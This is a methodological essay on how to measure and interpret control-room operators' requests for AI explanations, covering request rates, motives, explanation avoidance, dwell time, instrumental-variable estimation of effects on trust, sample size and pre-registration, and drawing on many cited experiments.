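The average request rate of 18% describes none of the operators, whose own rates are 0%, 7% or 100%. It also doesn't show that the 30 operators who always press the button make 83% of the requests. Including them makes the group's rate look almost the same whether the AI is wrong (22.5%) or right (17%). The occasional users are much more selective, opening explanations on 17% of wrong labels and 4% of right ones. A chart with one bar for each level of use would show these differences. The share of operators who open at least one explanation also depends on the length of the experiment, since 60 alarms offer more chances to press the button than ten.

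Choosing the denominator is a problem in real studies too. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. They could ask to see ChatGPT's answer to each statement, and they could request an explanation only after opening the answer. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants opened the answer on 30% of statements and the explanation on 23%. Individual rates for explanations ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation as large as the average, and about a third of participants never opened one.

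People requested an explanation on 23% of all statements, but on most statements they had not revealed the answer and so had no explanation button to press. When they had the button, they pressed it about three-quarters of the time. Both figures are correct, but neither predicts how often operators will request explanations in the control room, where they see the label without asking.

### Why people ask

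Much of the theory comes from research on expert systems, which Gregor and Benbasat reviewed in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999). They identified three circumstances in which explanations matter to users: when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they lack a particular piece of knowledge needed to help solve the problem. Even then, people appear not to use explanations that take too much effort to get, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing them automatically where this would not intrude, or putting them behind a link.

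Each of these motives should leave a different pattern in the log. Operators who ask because a label surprises them will press the button when the label contradicts the readings. Those who want to learn will press it often in their first weeks and then less. Those who lack knowledge will press it when they work on unfamiliar equipment. If effort is the obstacle, requests should rise when the company shortens the text or removes a click. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's written explanation of a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

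Researchers began to study patterns in explanation requests in the 1990s. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, proposed that requests depend on the user's expertise, the type of explanation and how much the user agrees with the system. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, analysed what people said aloud while using a financial analysis system, to learn when and why they turned to its explanations.

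In an experiment in *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001), people used explanations more when they had to contribute to the solution themselves, which supports the third motive. The difference was larger among those who had explored the explanations more fully during guided practice, so the company's ten practice alarms could affect the request rate for the rest of the session. People who opened more explanations also solved problems better, though this may be because better problem-solvers open more explanations.

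Recent work emphasizes surprise as the main reason people want an explanation. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) cites a survey of AI practitioners which found that people without AI expertise most often need an explanation of a particular output because it surprised them. They usually want to know why the AI produced that output instead of the one they expected, so the explanation should address the difference. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users wanted an explanation as soon as they saw an irrelevant recommendation, and also when content was unfamiliar. Response times are consistent with this, since participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

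The company can test for surprise without asking operators what surprised them. In the first session of its experiment, about 100 operators judge each alarm without the AI. If 70 of them disagree with the AI's label, that label will probably surprise most operators in the second session. If only five disagree, it will probably surprise few. Plotting each alarm's request rate against this disagreement shows how closely requests correlate with surprise.

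Personal traits have been poor predictors of requests. Mei and colleagues gave volunteers a questionnaire on how they make decisions, including their tendency to leave decisions to others, which psychologists call buckpassing. Volunteers who scored high on buckpassing opened the AI's answer on 33% of statements, compared with 25% for low scorers. After adjustment for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, this effect was borderline (p = 0.06), and buckpassing had no significant effect on opening explanations.

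Graduate education nearly doubled the odds of opening an explanation, and older people opened fewer. But all the traits that Mei and colleagues measured together explained only about 2% of the variation. Unexplained differences between people and between statements accounted for about another 45%. Some people are evidently much keener to open explanations than others, but researchers can't identify them in advance with a questionnaire like this one.

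### What a low request rate can mean

Operators may not ask for explanations because they already trust the AI, but *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) gives several other reasons. It applies Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people judge information by whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. In this theory, people are indifferent to information when they expect it to have no value, and avoid it when they expect its value to be negative. They can also misjudge that value. After weeks with a system, a user may believe she knows how it works and skip explanations that would have corrected her. This is a position paper without new data, but its distinction between indifference and avoidance is useful because a log of explanation requests doesn't show which of the two kept an operator from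 asking.

Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) add time pressure to the list. People adjusted how closely they checked an AI's work according to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. When they were in a hurry, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some kept prompting the AI and approving its actions without thinking about the content, and some didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking. Operators who are asked afterwards why they didn't request an explanation will therefore give incomplete answers.

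The company needs a further measure for each possible cause:

| Why operators seldom ask | What to measure or vary | Result that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| They trust the AI | Measure trust before the session | Operators with higher trust ask less, even when they have plenty of time |
| They expect to learn nothing | Ask whether the last explanation told them anything new | Requests fade after a few uninformative explanations |
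| They have no time | Vary the pace of alarms at random | Requests rise when the pace slows |
| Asking takes too much effort | Vary the number of clicks or the length of the text at random | Requests rise when asking becomes easier |
| They would rather not know | Vary at random what the answer could cost them | Requests fall only where the answer could be unwelcome |

Several causes can operate at once, and trust is the hardest to confirm because the company can't assign it at random. Operators who trust the AI may also be more experienced, and experienced operators may need fewer explanations regardless of trust. Mei and colleagues' results are also a reason not to assume that trust always reduces requests. Volunteers who thought that conversational AI usually or always gives correct information had about 30% higher odds of opening the AI's answer, but they were not significantly more or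 less likely to open the explanation.

### Loan officers who avoided explanations

The best evidence of avoidance comes from Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, in which online participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same people, because Chan's registered plan (2025), *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, let only a quarter of participants choose whether to see the scores.

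Chan also varied the bonus, paying some participants a fixed 50 cents and others a dollar if the borrower repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the risk scores more often but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to a summary of *Preference for explainable AI* by the online library Altiorem.

The explanations could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them. Participants who learned this were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, against the AI's recommendation. Those paid by repayment could lose part of their bonus by doing so, and not knowing made it easier to follow the AI. In two further conditions, Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender, and the effect of the bonus on avoiding explanations weakened in both. This supports the interpretation,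 because these changes should have made little difference if participants had simply wanted to save reading time.

More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, but the repayment bonus changed that rate by only about nine percentage points. Most of those who skipped it probably had other reasons, which the experiment does not identify. The participants also made a single decision for a small bonus, whereas an operator decides about alarms all day and faces the consequences.

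Control room operators could face the same temptation. If they earn a bonus for uninterrupted production, they may not want to know why the AI called a gas alarm false, since a poor reason would oblige them to stop the line. In the simulator, the company could pay half the operators a production bonus and the other half a flat amount. If the bonus reduced explanation requests for "false alarm" labels but not for "real fault" labels, operators would probably be avoiding the explanations.

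### What people would pay for an explanation

Pressing a free button shows only that an operator valued the explanation more than the effort of asking. To measure how much people value explanations, Chan ran a second experiment in which participants bid for them, described in the registration *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025). Participants predicted whether a loan applicant whom an AI had labelled high risk had repaid a loan, and they earned more if they were right. They stated the most they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label. In this kind of auction, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the participant buys at that price if it is no higher than the bid. Bidding too low risks missing a worthwhile purchase and bidding too high risks overpaying, so the best bid is what the explanation is worth to the participant.

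Chan planned to show some buyers the explanation before they made their prediction and others only afterwards. An explanation that arrives afterwards can't improve the prediction, so a bid for it measures curiosity. The extra amount people bid for an early explanation measures how useful they expect it to be. A control room could approximate this by offering the "Why?" button before the operator's decision on some alarms and only after it on others.

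The main result concerns people who know something the AI doesn't. The applicant had a two-year employment gap, and in the AI's training data such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. After making a first bid, participants read a note explaining that this applicant had spent the two years in an accredited training programme. The note made the explanation more valuable, because participants would have good reason to doubt the AI's label if the explanation cited the gap, but no new reason if it cited something else. Yet bids fell by 25.6%. They rose, by 23.7%, only among participants whom Chan had guided through these two possibilities.

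Private knowledge should make an explanation more valuable. Suppose a control-room technician knows that sensor 14 is unreliable. Half of the "real fault" labels depend on that sensor, and 70% of those are wrong, compared with 20% of the others. Without explanations she can't tell which labels depend on the sensor, so her best policy is to accept them all, and she is right 55% of the time. With explanations she can reject the labels that depend on sensor 14 and accept the rest, which makes her right 75% of the time (70% for the first group and 80% for the second). A colleague who sees the same explanations but doesn't know about the sensor has no reason to doubt any of the labels and stays at 55%. The technician therefore gains more from the explanation button, but Chan's result suggests that she may not realise it.

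All participants bid first without the note and then with it, so some of the fall in bids may come from bidding twice. Repetition alone can't explain why bids rose among the guided participants, who followed the same order. But the guidance also pointed out that the explanation could be useful, and some people may have raised their bids because of that hint. Even so, a short walk-through would be easy to add to operator training, and trainers could use the log to check whether it increased requests from operators with relevant knowledge.

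### Opening an explanation and reading it

An operator can open an explanation without reading it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* tried to measure this. Its participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To check attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the student's data and the AI. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

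The researchers at first concluded that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously, but then found reasons to doubt their test. Participants were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory study. Those who gave their final answer in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The researchers also decided that they had hidden the instruction too well and put it in the easiest task. Every participant had already answered that task correctly, and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Participants who found the instruction might have ignored it because it told them to give an answer they knew was wrong.

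We can't infer much from the 87% about how people read an explanation they have asked for, because all the explanations in this study appeared automatically. Someone who presses a button for an explanation has at least shown some interest. The researchers conclude only that people probably don't read explanations in detail when the task is easy and the AI's suggestion is unsurprising.

Dwell time, meaning how long an explanation stays open, gives an upper limit on how much of it an operator could have read. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read. The operator in the log above had hers open for 4.5 seconds, so she read at most about half of it. That may have been enough if she only wanted to know which sensor the label depended on. A long dwell time is harder to interpret, because the operator could have been reading closely, struggling with the wording or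 answering the telephone.

Researchers also differ in which interval they measure. Mei and colleagues measured the time from the request for an explanation to the final answer, which averaged 14.3 seconds. By that definition, the operator in the log spent 12.8 seconds on an explanation that was visible for 4.5. The times in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* also run until the final decision, and people need a few seconds to decide even without an explanation. Compared with a suggestion alone, this time was 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with a text. The researchers attributed much of the difference to the text taking longer to read. Dwell times are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar length and format. Medians are also safer than averages, since a few participants took several minutes and pulled the average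 up to 13.2 seconds, more than twice the median of 5.9.

Despite these limits, reading time can reveal differences that the request rate misses. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their knowledge of nutrition as below average were not significantly more likely to open explanations than people who rated it above average, but they spent 4.2 seconds longer on them. People spent 0.4 seconds less on explanations for each additional point they scored on the 12-point buckpassing scale. More vigilant people, who gather information thoroughly before deciding, spent longer.

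Taking more time does not guarantee better judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to respond when the AI's explanations were extremely persuasive. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. A short response time also does not prove that people ignored the AI. Alufaisan and Marusich found that adding an explanation to a prediction did not noticeably lengthen response times. When asked how they had made their decisions, 80 of the 135 people who had worked with the AI described using the data and did not mention the AI, even though its predictions had made decisions more accurate, so operators' own accounts of what they used are not a reliable substitute for a log.

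### Eye tracking and comprehension questions

Eye tracking can show which parts of an open explanation an operator looked at, if any. It can distinguish an operator who read about sensor 14 from one who left the panel open and watched the pressure gauge, but it can't show whether the operator understood the words. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* also notes that people who have to install eye-tracking software know that it tracks where they look, and may read more carefully as a result.

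Comprehension questions, such as "Which sensor counted most towards this label?", test understanding directly. But an operator who expects one after every alarm will start reading explanations in order to answer it. One solution is to ask about a few recent alarms at the end of the session, without warning. Some operators will have forgotten the explanations by then, and others will guess correctly from their knowledge of the plant. To check for guessing, the company should put the same questions to operators who had no explanation button. If those operators do just as well, correct answers are not evidence that the others read the explanations.

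Researchers can use the planted explanations to check, without cameras or questions, whether the content of an explanation affects operators' decisions. Operators can't tell whether an explanation reveals a mistake or hides it until they press the button. Suppose that, after opening the explanation, they reject 60% of the wrong labels when it reveals the mistake and 35% when it hides it, while operators without the button reject both kinds of label equally often. The difference would show that the content affected decisions. If there were no difference, operators might have skipped the text or read it without seeing why the label was wrong, and the comprehension questions could help to tell which.

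## Separating the effect of explanations from the kind of operator who opens them

With the trust scores and the log, the company can compare operators who opened explanations with operators who didn't. Suppose that 80 of the 200 operators with the "Why?" button are requesters, who open at least one explanation (a smaller share than in the log described earlier), and the other 120 never press it. Trust averages 3.40 out of 5 among requesters and 3.77 among non-requesters. Explanations therefore seem to have lowered trust by 0.37 points, although the same experiment can also yield an estimate that they raised requesters' trust by 0.30 points.

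### Why the obvious comparison fails

Operators who request explanations are often those who were already unsure about the AI or distrusted it, so they would probably have scored lower on trust than their colleagues even without the button. Randomly assigning the button doesn't prevent this self-selection, because the operators who get it still decide for themselves whether to press it. In a control room where AI enthusiasts pressed it most, the bias would instead make explanations look better for trust than they are.

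A heart trial shows how such comparisons can mislead. In *Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure*, Angrist, Ferman and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data on 5,179 patients randomly assigned to either an invasive procedure to restore blood flow or medication alone. In the first group, 80% had the procedure within a year. In the second, 12% had it within a year and 29% by the fifth year. When the researchers compared patients by the treatment they actually received, the estimated benefit to quality of life faded over time, largely because the patients who switched to the procedure were relatively sick, while those who went without it despite their assignment were increasingly healthy. When the researchers based the analysis on the random assignment, they found a lasting gain of about four points on a scale where patients averaged around 90.

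The company could try to correct for self-selection by comparing requesters and non-requesters with the same experience and baseline trust. That works only if these traits account for every relevant difference between the two groups. Mei and colleagues' results are discouraging because the traits they measured barely predicted requests. A questionnaire also can't record that an operator opened an explanation because she had just heard a pump make an odd noise.

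### Deriving the effect on requesters

The remedy starts from the comparison that the company did randomise.

1. The 200 operators with the button average 3.62 and the 200 without it average 3.50. The availability effect is therefore 0.12.
2. In the group with the button, 40% are requesters. Because assignment was random, about 40% of the other group would also have opened explanations if they could. The company can't tell which operators these are, but it knows roughly how many there are.
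3. Each group's average is a mixture of requesters (40%) and non-requesters (60%), so the availability effect is a mixture too:

 0.12 = 0.40 × effect on requesters + 0.60 × effect on non-requesters

4. If a button that an operator never presses has no effect on her, the last term is zero.
5. What remains is

 effect on requesters = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30.

This also explains the misleading −0.37 difference in average trust between requesters and non-requesters. If explanations raised the requesters' average by 0.30 to reach 3.40, it would have been 3.10 without them. That is 0.67 below the non-requesters' average, and the explanations closed less than half of that gap.

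Researchers have other ways to compare the groups, and the same data give a different answer for each:

| Comparison | Difference in trust |
|---|---|
| Requesters and non-requesters, all with the button | −0.37 |
| Requesters and everyone else in the experiment | −0.20 |
| Requesters and operators without the button | −0.10 |
| All operators with the button and all without it | +0.12 |
| The availability effect divided by the share of requesters | +0.30 |

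The second row is an "as-treated" analysis. The third is a "per-protocol" analysis, which drops operators who had the button but didn't use it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) advises against per-protocol analysis and notes that randomisation doesn't justify the as-treated analysis.

In *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, Bloom (1984) worked out corrections of this kind for people who are offered a place on a programme but don't take part. Imbens and Angrist (1994) generalised the reasoning and called the result the local average treatment effect, because it applies only to people whose behaviour the assignment changes. Economists call the random assignment an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences whether people receive a treatment and affects the outcome only in that way. Researchers also call the availability effect the "intention-to-treat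 effect", and the effect on requesters the "complier average causal effect" or, as in a report for the U.S. Department of Labor (2017), the "treatment-on-the-treated" effect.

Dividing by 0.40 increases the estimate but doesn't strengthen the evidence. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives the rule of thumb that the standard error grows in the same proportion. The company's standard error of 0.08 therefore becomes 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.69. The effect on requesters could be zero, as could the effect of availability. The 40% is also an estimate, but accounting for its uncertainty would widen the interval by only about 3%.

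### What has to be true

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start. The division needs four further assumptions:

1. Operators without the button don't see explanations. If 5% of them read one on a colleague's screen, the company should divide by 0.35, the difference between the two groups' shares, which gives 0.34.
2. One operator's button doesn't change another operator's trust. A requester who tells her whole shift that the AI ignores the inlet valve has passed on the explanation to people in both groups.
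3. Nobody opens explanations only when she lacks the button. This is true automatically here, because operators without it can't open any.
4. The button has no effect on operators who never press it. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* calls it a strong assumption that random assignment does not support, so researchers have to argue for it case by case. An operator who never presses the button may still find it reassuring that the AI can explain its output. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* draws on work on placebo explanations to suggest that a justification can raise trust regardless of its content. Operators who don't press the button see no justification, but they do know that one is available.

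Suppose the button's presence raises non-requesters' trust by 0.05 points. They make up 60% of the group, so they contribute 0.03 to the availability effect, and only 0.09 is left for the requesters:

effect on requesters = (0.12 − 0.60 × 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.225

If the button reassures non-requesters enough to raise their trust by 0.05 points, a change too small for any questionnaire to detect reliably, the estimated effect on requesters falls by a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.225. If it raises their trust by 0.20, the estimated effect falls to zero. If the button makes non-requesters suspicious and lowers their trust by 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.375. The company should publish this range alongside the 0.30. The presence of the button may also reassure requesters, in which case part of even the 0.225 is unrelated to the content of the explanations.

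Asking operators why they never opened an explanation can help show whether the button's presence alone could have affected their trust. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports that nine users with an optional explanation never opened it. Three hadn't noticed the button, so it could hardly have reassured them. Two wanted to concentrate on the problem they were solving. The other four saw no need for an explanation, and their trust might have depended on knowing that the button was there.

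The result also depends on who counts as a requester. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to define in advance what counts as using the AI, such as using it on more than 80% of tasks. That threshold would be a mistake in this calculation. If only 30 of the 200 operators opened explanations that often, the company would compute 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80, which credits those 30 with the whole change in trust, including any change among the 50 who opened fewer. Counting anyone who opened at least one explanation avoids this, but the result then averages operators who read one explanation with operators who read sixty.

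Another option is to divide the effect by the amount of use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, randomly assigned agents access to an AI assistant and estimated the effect per unit of usage. If operators with the button opened explanations on 10% of alarms, the same method would give 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2 points for going from opening no explanations to opening all of them. Taken literally, this is correct only if the sixtieth explanation changes trust as much as the first, which is hard to believe.

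### Operators the estimate leaves out

The 0.30 applies only to operators who chose to open explanations, so the company can't use it to predict what would happen if it showed explanations to everybody. Reading them could in principle move the non-requesters' average trust from 3.77 to anywhere on the 1-to-5 scale. The average effect on all operators could then lie anywhere from −1.54 to +0.86, a range too wide to be useful.

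The company could narrow this range by assuming that non-requesters would respond as requesters do. However, if neither group had read anything, requesters would average 3.10 and non-requesters 3.77, which gives little reason to treat them as interchangeable. Who counts as a requester also depends on the experiment. With a bigger button or a quieter shift, different operators would request explanations, and the effect on them might be different.

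### Designs that help

If a company has already given everyone the button and can't take it away, it can randomise a prompt, such as a line beside the label that reads "You can view the reasons for this label." *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) recommends random encouragement where a firm has to release a feature to all its users. EGAP cites a medical example: researchers sent a letter encouraging flu vaccination to a random set of physicians, then counted flu-related hospital visits among their patients.

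Suppose the prompt raises the share of operators who open explanations from 40% to 65%, and trust is 0.06 points higher in the prompted group. The effect on operators whom the prompt persuaded to open explanations is 0.06 / (0.65 − 0.40) = 0.24 points. These operators differ from the original requesters, who would have opened explanations anyway. The third assumption could fail if the prompt irritates an operator into ignoring explanations she would otherwise have read. Wording such as "Check the reasons for this label" could also change operators' trust even if they never opened the panel, because it would warn them that the label might be wrong.

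Prompts also have to get operators to look at explanations more. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, users did so when the first page of the explanation appeared together with the hint. Ten of the 20 users in that group also got a warning when they tried to close the explanation early, but most of those ten closed it anyway. The researchers therefore credit the increase mainly to showing the page upfront. However, showing it upfront is close to giving an automatic explanation, so it may change trust among people who only glance at the page.

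A button that returns no explanation solves a different problem. In the group without a button, the company can't see which operators would request explanations. *Baseline, Placebo, and Treatment* (Gerber, Green and colleagues, 2010) studied recorded phone calls that encouraged people to vote. According to EGAP, a placebo group received calls about recycling, so the researchers could compare the people who answered the phone in each group. In the control room, the placebo group's button would open a panel saying that no explanation is available. Operators would soon stop pressing it, but the first press is enough to identify a requester, and it comes before she knows what the panel contains.

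The company could then compare requesters in one group with requesters in the other. Both groups have a button, so any reassurance from its presence cancels out. The estimate is also more precise, with a standard error of about 0.13 if there are 80 requesters in each group, compared with 0.20 for the division. However, an empty panel is annoying. If it lowered trust from 3.10 to 3.00, the explanations would seem to have an effect of 0.40 instead of 0.30. Gerber and colleagues favour adding a third group that receives neither the placebo nor the treatment, which would show whether the dummy button changes trust by itself.

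The most informative design shows explanations at random whether or not the operator asks. The simulator records whether she presses the button in the first ten seconds. It then displays the explanation on a random half of all alarms and withholds it on the rest. For wrong labels, the results might look like this:

| | Explanation withheld | Explanation shown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator asked | 65% rejected | 50% rejected | −15 points |
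| Operator didn't ask | 40% rejected | 30% rejected | −10 points |

The full table shows that explanations lead some operators to accept wrong labels they would otherwise have rejected. An ordinary log would contain only two of the table's cells, because operators see only the explanations they ask for. It would show operators rejecting 50% of wrong labels after opening an explanation and 40% otherwise, and the company would wrongly conclude that explanations help operators catch mistakes. The full table also gives the effect on operators who didn't ask, which can't be calculated by division.

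### The same problem from one alarm to the next

Self-selection remains a problem even if a company compares each operator with herself, on alarms where she did and didn't open an explanation. This comparison removes differences between operators but not differences between alarms. She opens explanations on the alarms that puzzle her, and she would have rejected more labels on those alarms anyway. The unaided judgements from the first session show which alarms most people find puzzling, but not which ones puzzled her.

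Randomising the button separately for each alarm deals with this but allows carry-over between alarms. Suppose operators catch half the AI's mistakes without any explanations. After reading a few, they learn that the AI ignores the inlet valve, so they check the valve themselves on every alarm and catch 70%. From then on they do equally well with and without the button, so a comparison between alarms shows no effect. Comparing these operators with others who never had the button would show the full 20-point gain.

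Comparing an operator with herself becomes even less reliable if the button is switched on and off in blocks of, say, ten alarms. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) proves that standard regressions for this kind of comparison give a biased estimate of the immediate effect when earlier treatments carry over and each assignment is correlated with the next. Randomizing the button independently for each alarm avoids that correlation, but the carry-over remains.

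Sojitra and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects* that, when people are free to ignore what they are offered, researchers can use repeated randomisation to recover the effect of a treatment at a single point in time among those who would take it up at that point. Estimating the combined effect of taking it at several points requires a further assumption, for example that anyone who accepts once will accept every later offer. Operators don't behave like that, since they open one explanation and skip the next three. To measure how the button affects trust over a whole session, the company should therefore assign it to operators for the whole session, as its protocol does. It can randomise by alarm in a separate experiment to measure how an explanation affects the decision at hand.

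### How many operators the company needs

If every operator opened explanations and they raised trust by 0.30 points, the company would need about 112 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 40% open them, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.12 points, and detecting it takes about 700 operators in each group, as calculated earlier. The required number is proportional to the inverse square of the share who open explanations, so a 40% share requires 6.25 times as many operators as a 100% share (1 / 0.40²), and a 10% share requires 100 times as many. For prompts, the formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations* uses the increase in the share, so testing the prompt that raised it by 25 points would require 16 times as many.

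The rule can overstate the loss of power. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie shows that less power is lost when the people who would gain most take part. In his example, an experiment with 99.7% power at full participation drops to 64.7% when half take part at random, but only to 90.4% when the half who would gain most do so. This smaller loss may not apply in the control room, because Chan's bidding experiment suggests that people are poor judges of when they need an explanation.

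The simple rule can also underestimate the sample needed. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) shows that power depends on the average and spread of scores within each kind of participant, as well as on how many take part. Its method allows for the worst case. With 60% taking part and an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, EGAP's software example gives a total of 1,688 people, while the simple rule gives roughly 1,400.

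Collecting more decisions from each operator helps less than one might expect. The experiment produces 24,000 decisions, but an operator who accepted the last ten labels is more likely than her neighbour to accept the next. J-PAL's guide handles such clusters with the formula

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of decisions per operator and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between operators. With 60 decisions each and an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 6.9, and the 24,000 decisions carry about as much information as 3,500 independent ones. Giving everyone 120 alarms would raise that only to about 3,700, while doubling the number of operators would double it. Extra alarms do nothing for the questionnaire at the end of the session, which yields one score per operator however long she works.

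The analysis should therefore use a model that allows for differences between operators and between alarms. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) adds that such a model usually has to account for trial order, because people change during the trials.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

With a log, a questionnaire and several definitions of a requester, the company could calculate dozens of effects and publish the best-looking one. Pre-registration, or filing a dated plan before collecting any data, makes that harder to hide. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the availability effect the main result and reporting the effect on those who comply as a check. This order is right for the control room because the availability effect doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. It also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for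 new claims about AI's effects. Detecting a difference of 0.12 at that threshold would take nearly 1,200 operators per group.

Claims about subgroups need the most caution. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* describes a researcher who tests a hundred traits unrelated to the treatment or the outcome, and who can expect about five of them to look important by chance. The company should name its few subgroups in the plan and define them by things it knows beforehand, such as years of experience. It can't treat requesters as an ordinary subgroup, because it can't tell which operators in the group without the button would have used it.

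The study should also test directly whether the effect differs between groups, such as newcomers and veterans, as with Schemmer and colleagues' two measures. If half the operators are newcomers, the difference between the two groups' effects has a standard error of 0.16, twice that of the overall effect. The difference would have to exceed about 0.31 points to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the effect of the button. This is why the guidelines advise roughly four times the usual sample for such tests.

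The button can raise trust more in one subgroup than in another just because more of that subgroup opens explanations. Suppose it raises trust by 0.18 among newcomers, 60% of whom open explanations, and by 0.06 among veterans, 20% of whom do. The effect on operators who open explanations is then 0.30 in both subgroups, so the threefold difference doesn't show that explanations work better on newcomers.

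## What experiments with requested explanations have found

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) identified only one earlier experiment that let people choose how much an automated aid told them about its advice. Other experiments have also let people request explanations, but they differed in what people could request and in the conditions used for comparison. Some found higher trust and others found no difference. These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what the people without a choice saw.

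### Asking for information or stepping through it

In the earlier experiment, Vered, Howe and colleagues' *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (2020), people supervised several simulated vehicles with help from software agents that proposed courses of action. In one condition they had to step through the explanation in a fixed order, and in the other they could request information as they needed it. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people with the choice asked for information on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than those who followed the fixed order, and their decisions were about as accurate. Vered and colleagues also report that performance sometimes improved.

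Everyone in this experiment got some kind of explanation, so it can't show that explanations raise trust. It addresses the narrower question of whether people who are going to see explanations anyway should control which ones they see and when. Even here, it's unclear whether choosing raised trust or having to go through every step lowered it. An operator who had to click past three panels before accepting each label would probably think less of the AI by the end of her shift, however good the panels were. A condition that showed the whole explanation at once would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

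### Three levels of transparency

Tatasciore and colleagues did include such a condition, and another that explained very little. They use "transparency" for information about how an aid reached its advice, and they designed their displays with the Situation Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model, which distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What the aid reveals | What it might display about a pump alarm |
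|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its purpose and intentions | "Checking for a real fault, with most weight on vibration" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its advice | "Vibration is far above normal and rising" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen if the operator follows the advice | "If you stop the pump now, the bearing should last until the next service" |

The participants were students who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. The weight of each criterion changed from mission to mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. An aid called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 80% of the time. With low transparency, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each criterion, which is roughly level 1. With high transparency,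 the display covered all three levels. It also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, with bar charts of the conditions it had included and their effect on the score.

These charts gave students a fair chance of catching mistakes. Whenever the Recommender gave wrong advice, it had either overlooked a condition, which left a symbol missing from the chart, or miscalculated a condition's effect, which put a wrong number in the chart. On some missions the chart had an error too small to make the advice wrong, so students couldn't just reject the advice whenever they noticed an error.

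In the first experiment, 73 students worked with fixed low transparency, fixed high transparency and "adaptable" transparency, where they picked the level for each mission. When they had the choice, they picked high transparency on 39% of missions. Twelve students never picked it and four always did. The researchers had expected more interest. After seeing students' reluctance in a pilot study, they had made sure that the extra detail appeared without delay and didn't clutter the screen. Students chose high transparency for missions they rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the rest). They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of missions against 37%).

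Students made this choice after looking at the mission for six seconds, before the Recommender's advice appeared, so surprise at the advice could not have influenced them. In the second experiment, 88 other students saw the advice from the start and could click for more detail at any time, as operators can with the "Why?" button. They clicked on 43% of missions, only slightly more than in the first experiment, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Twenty-one students never clicked, and 12 clicked on every mission.

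### What the choice did for trust

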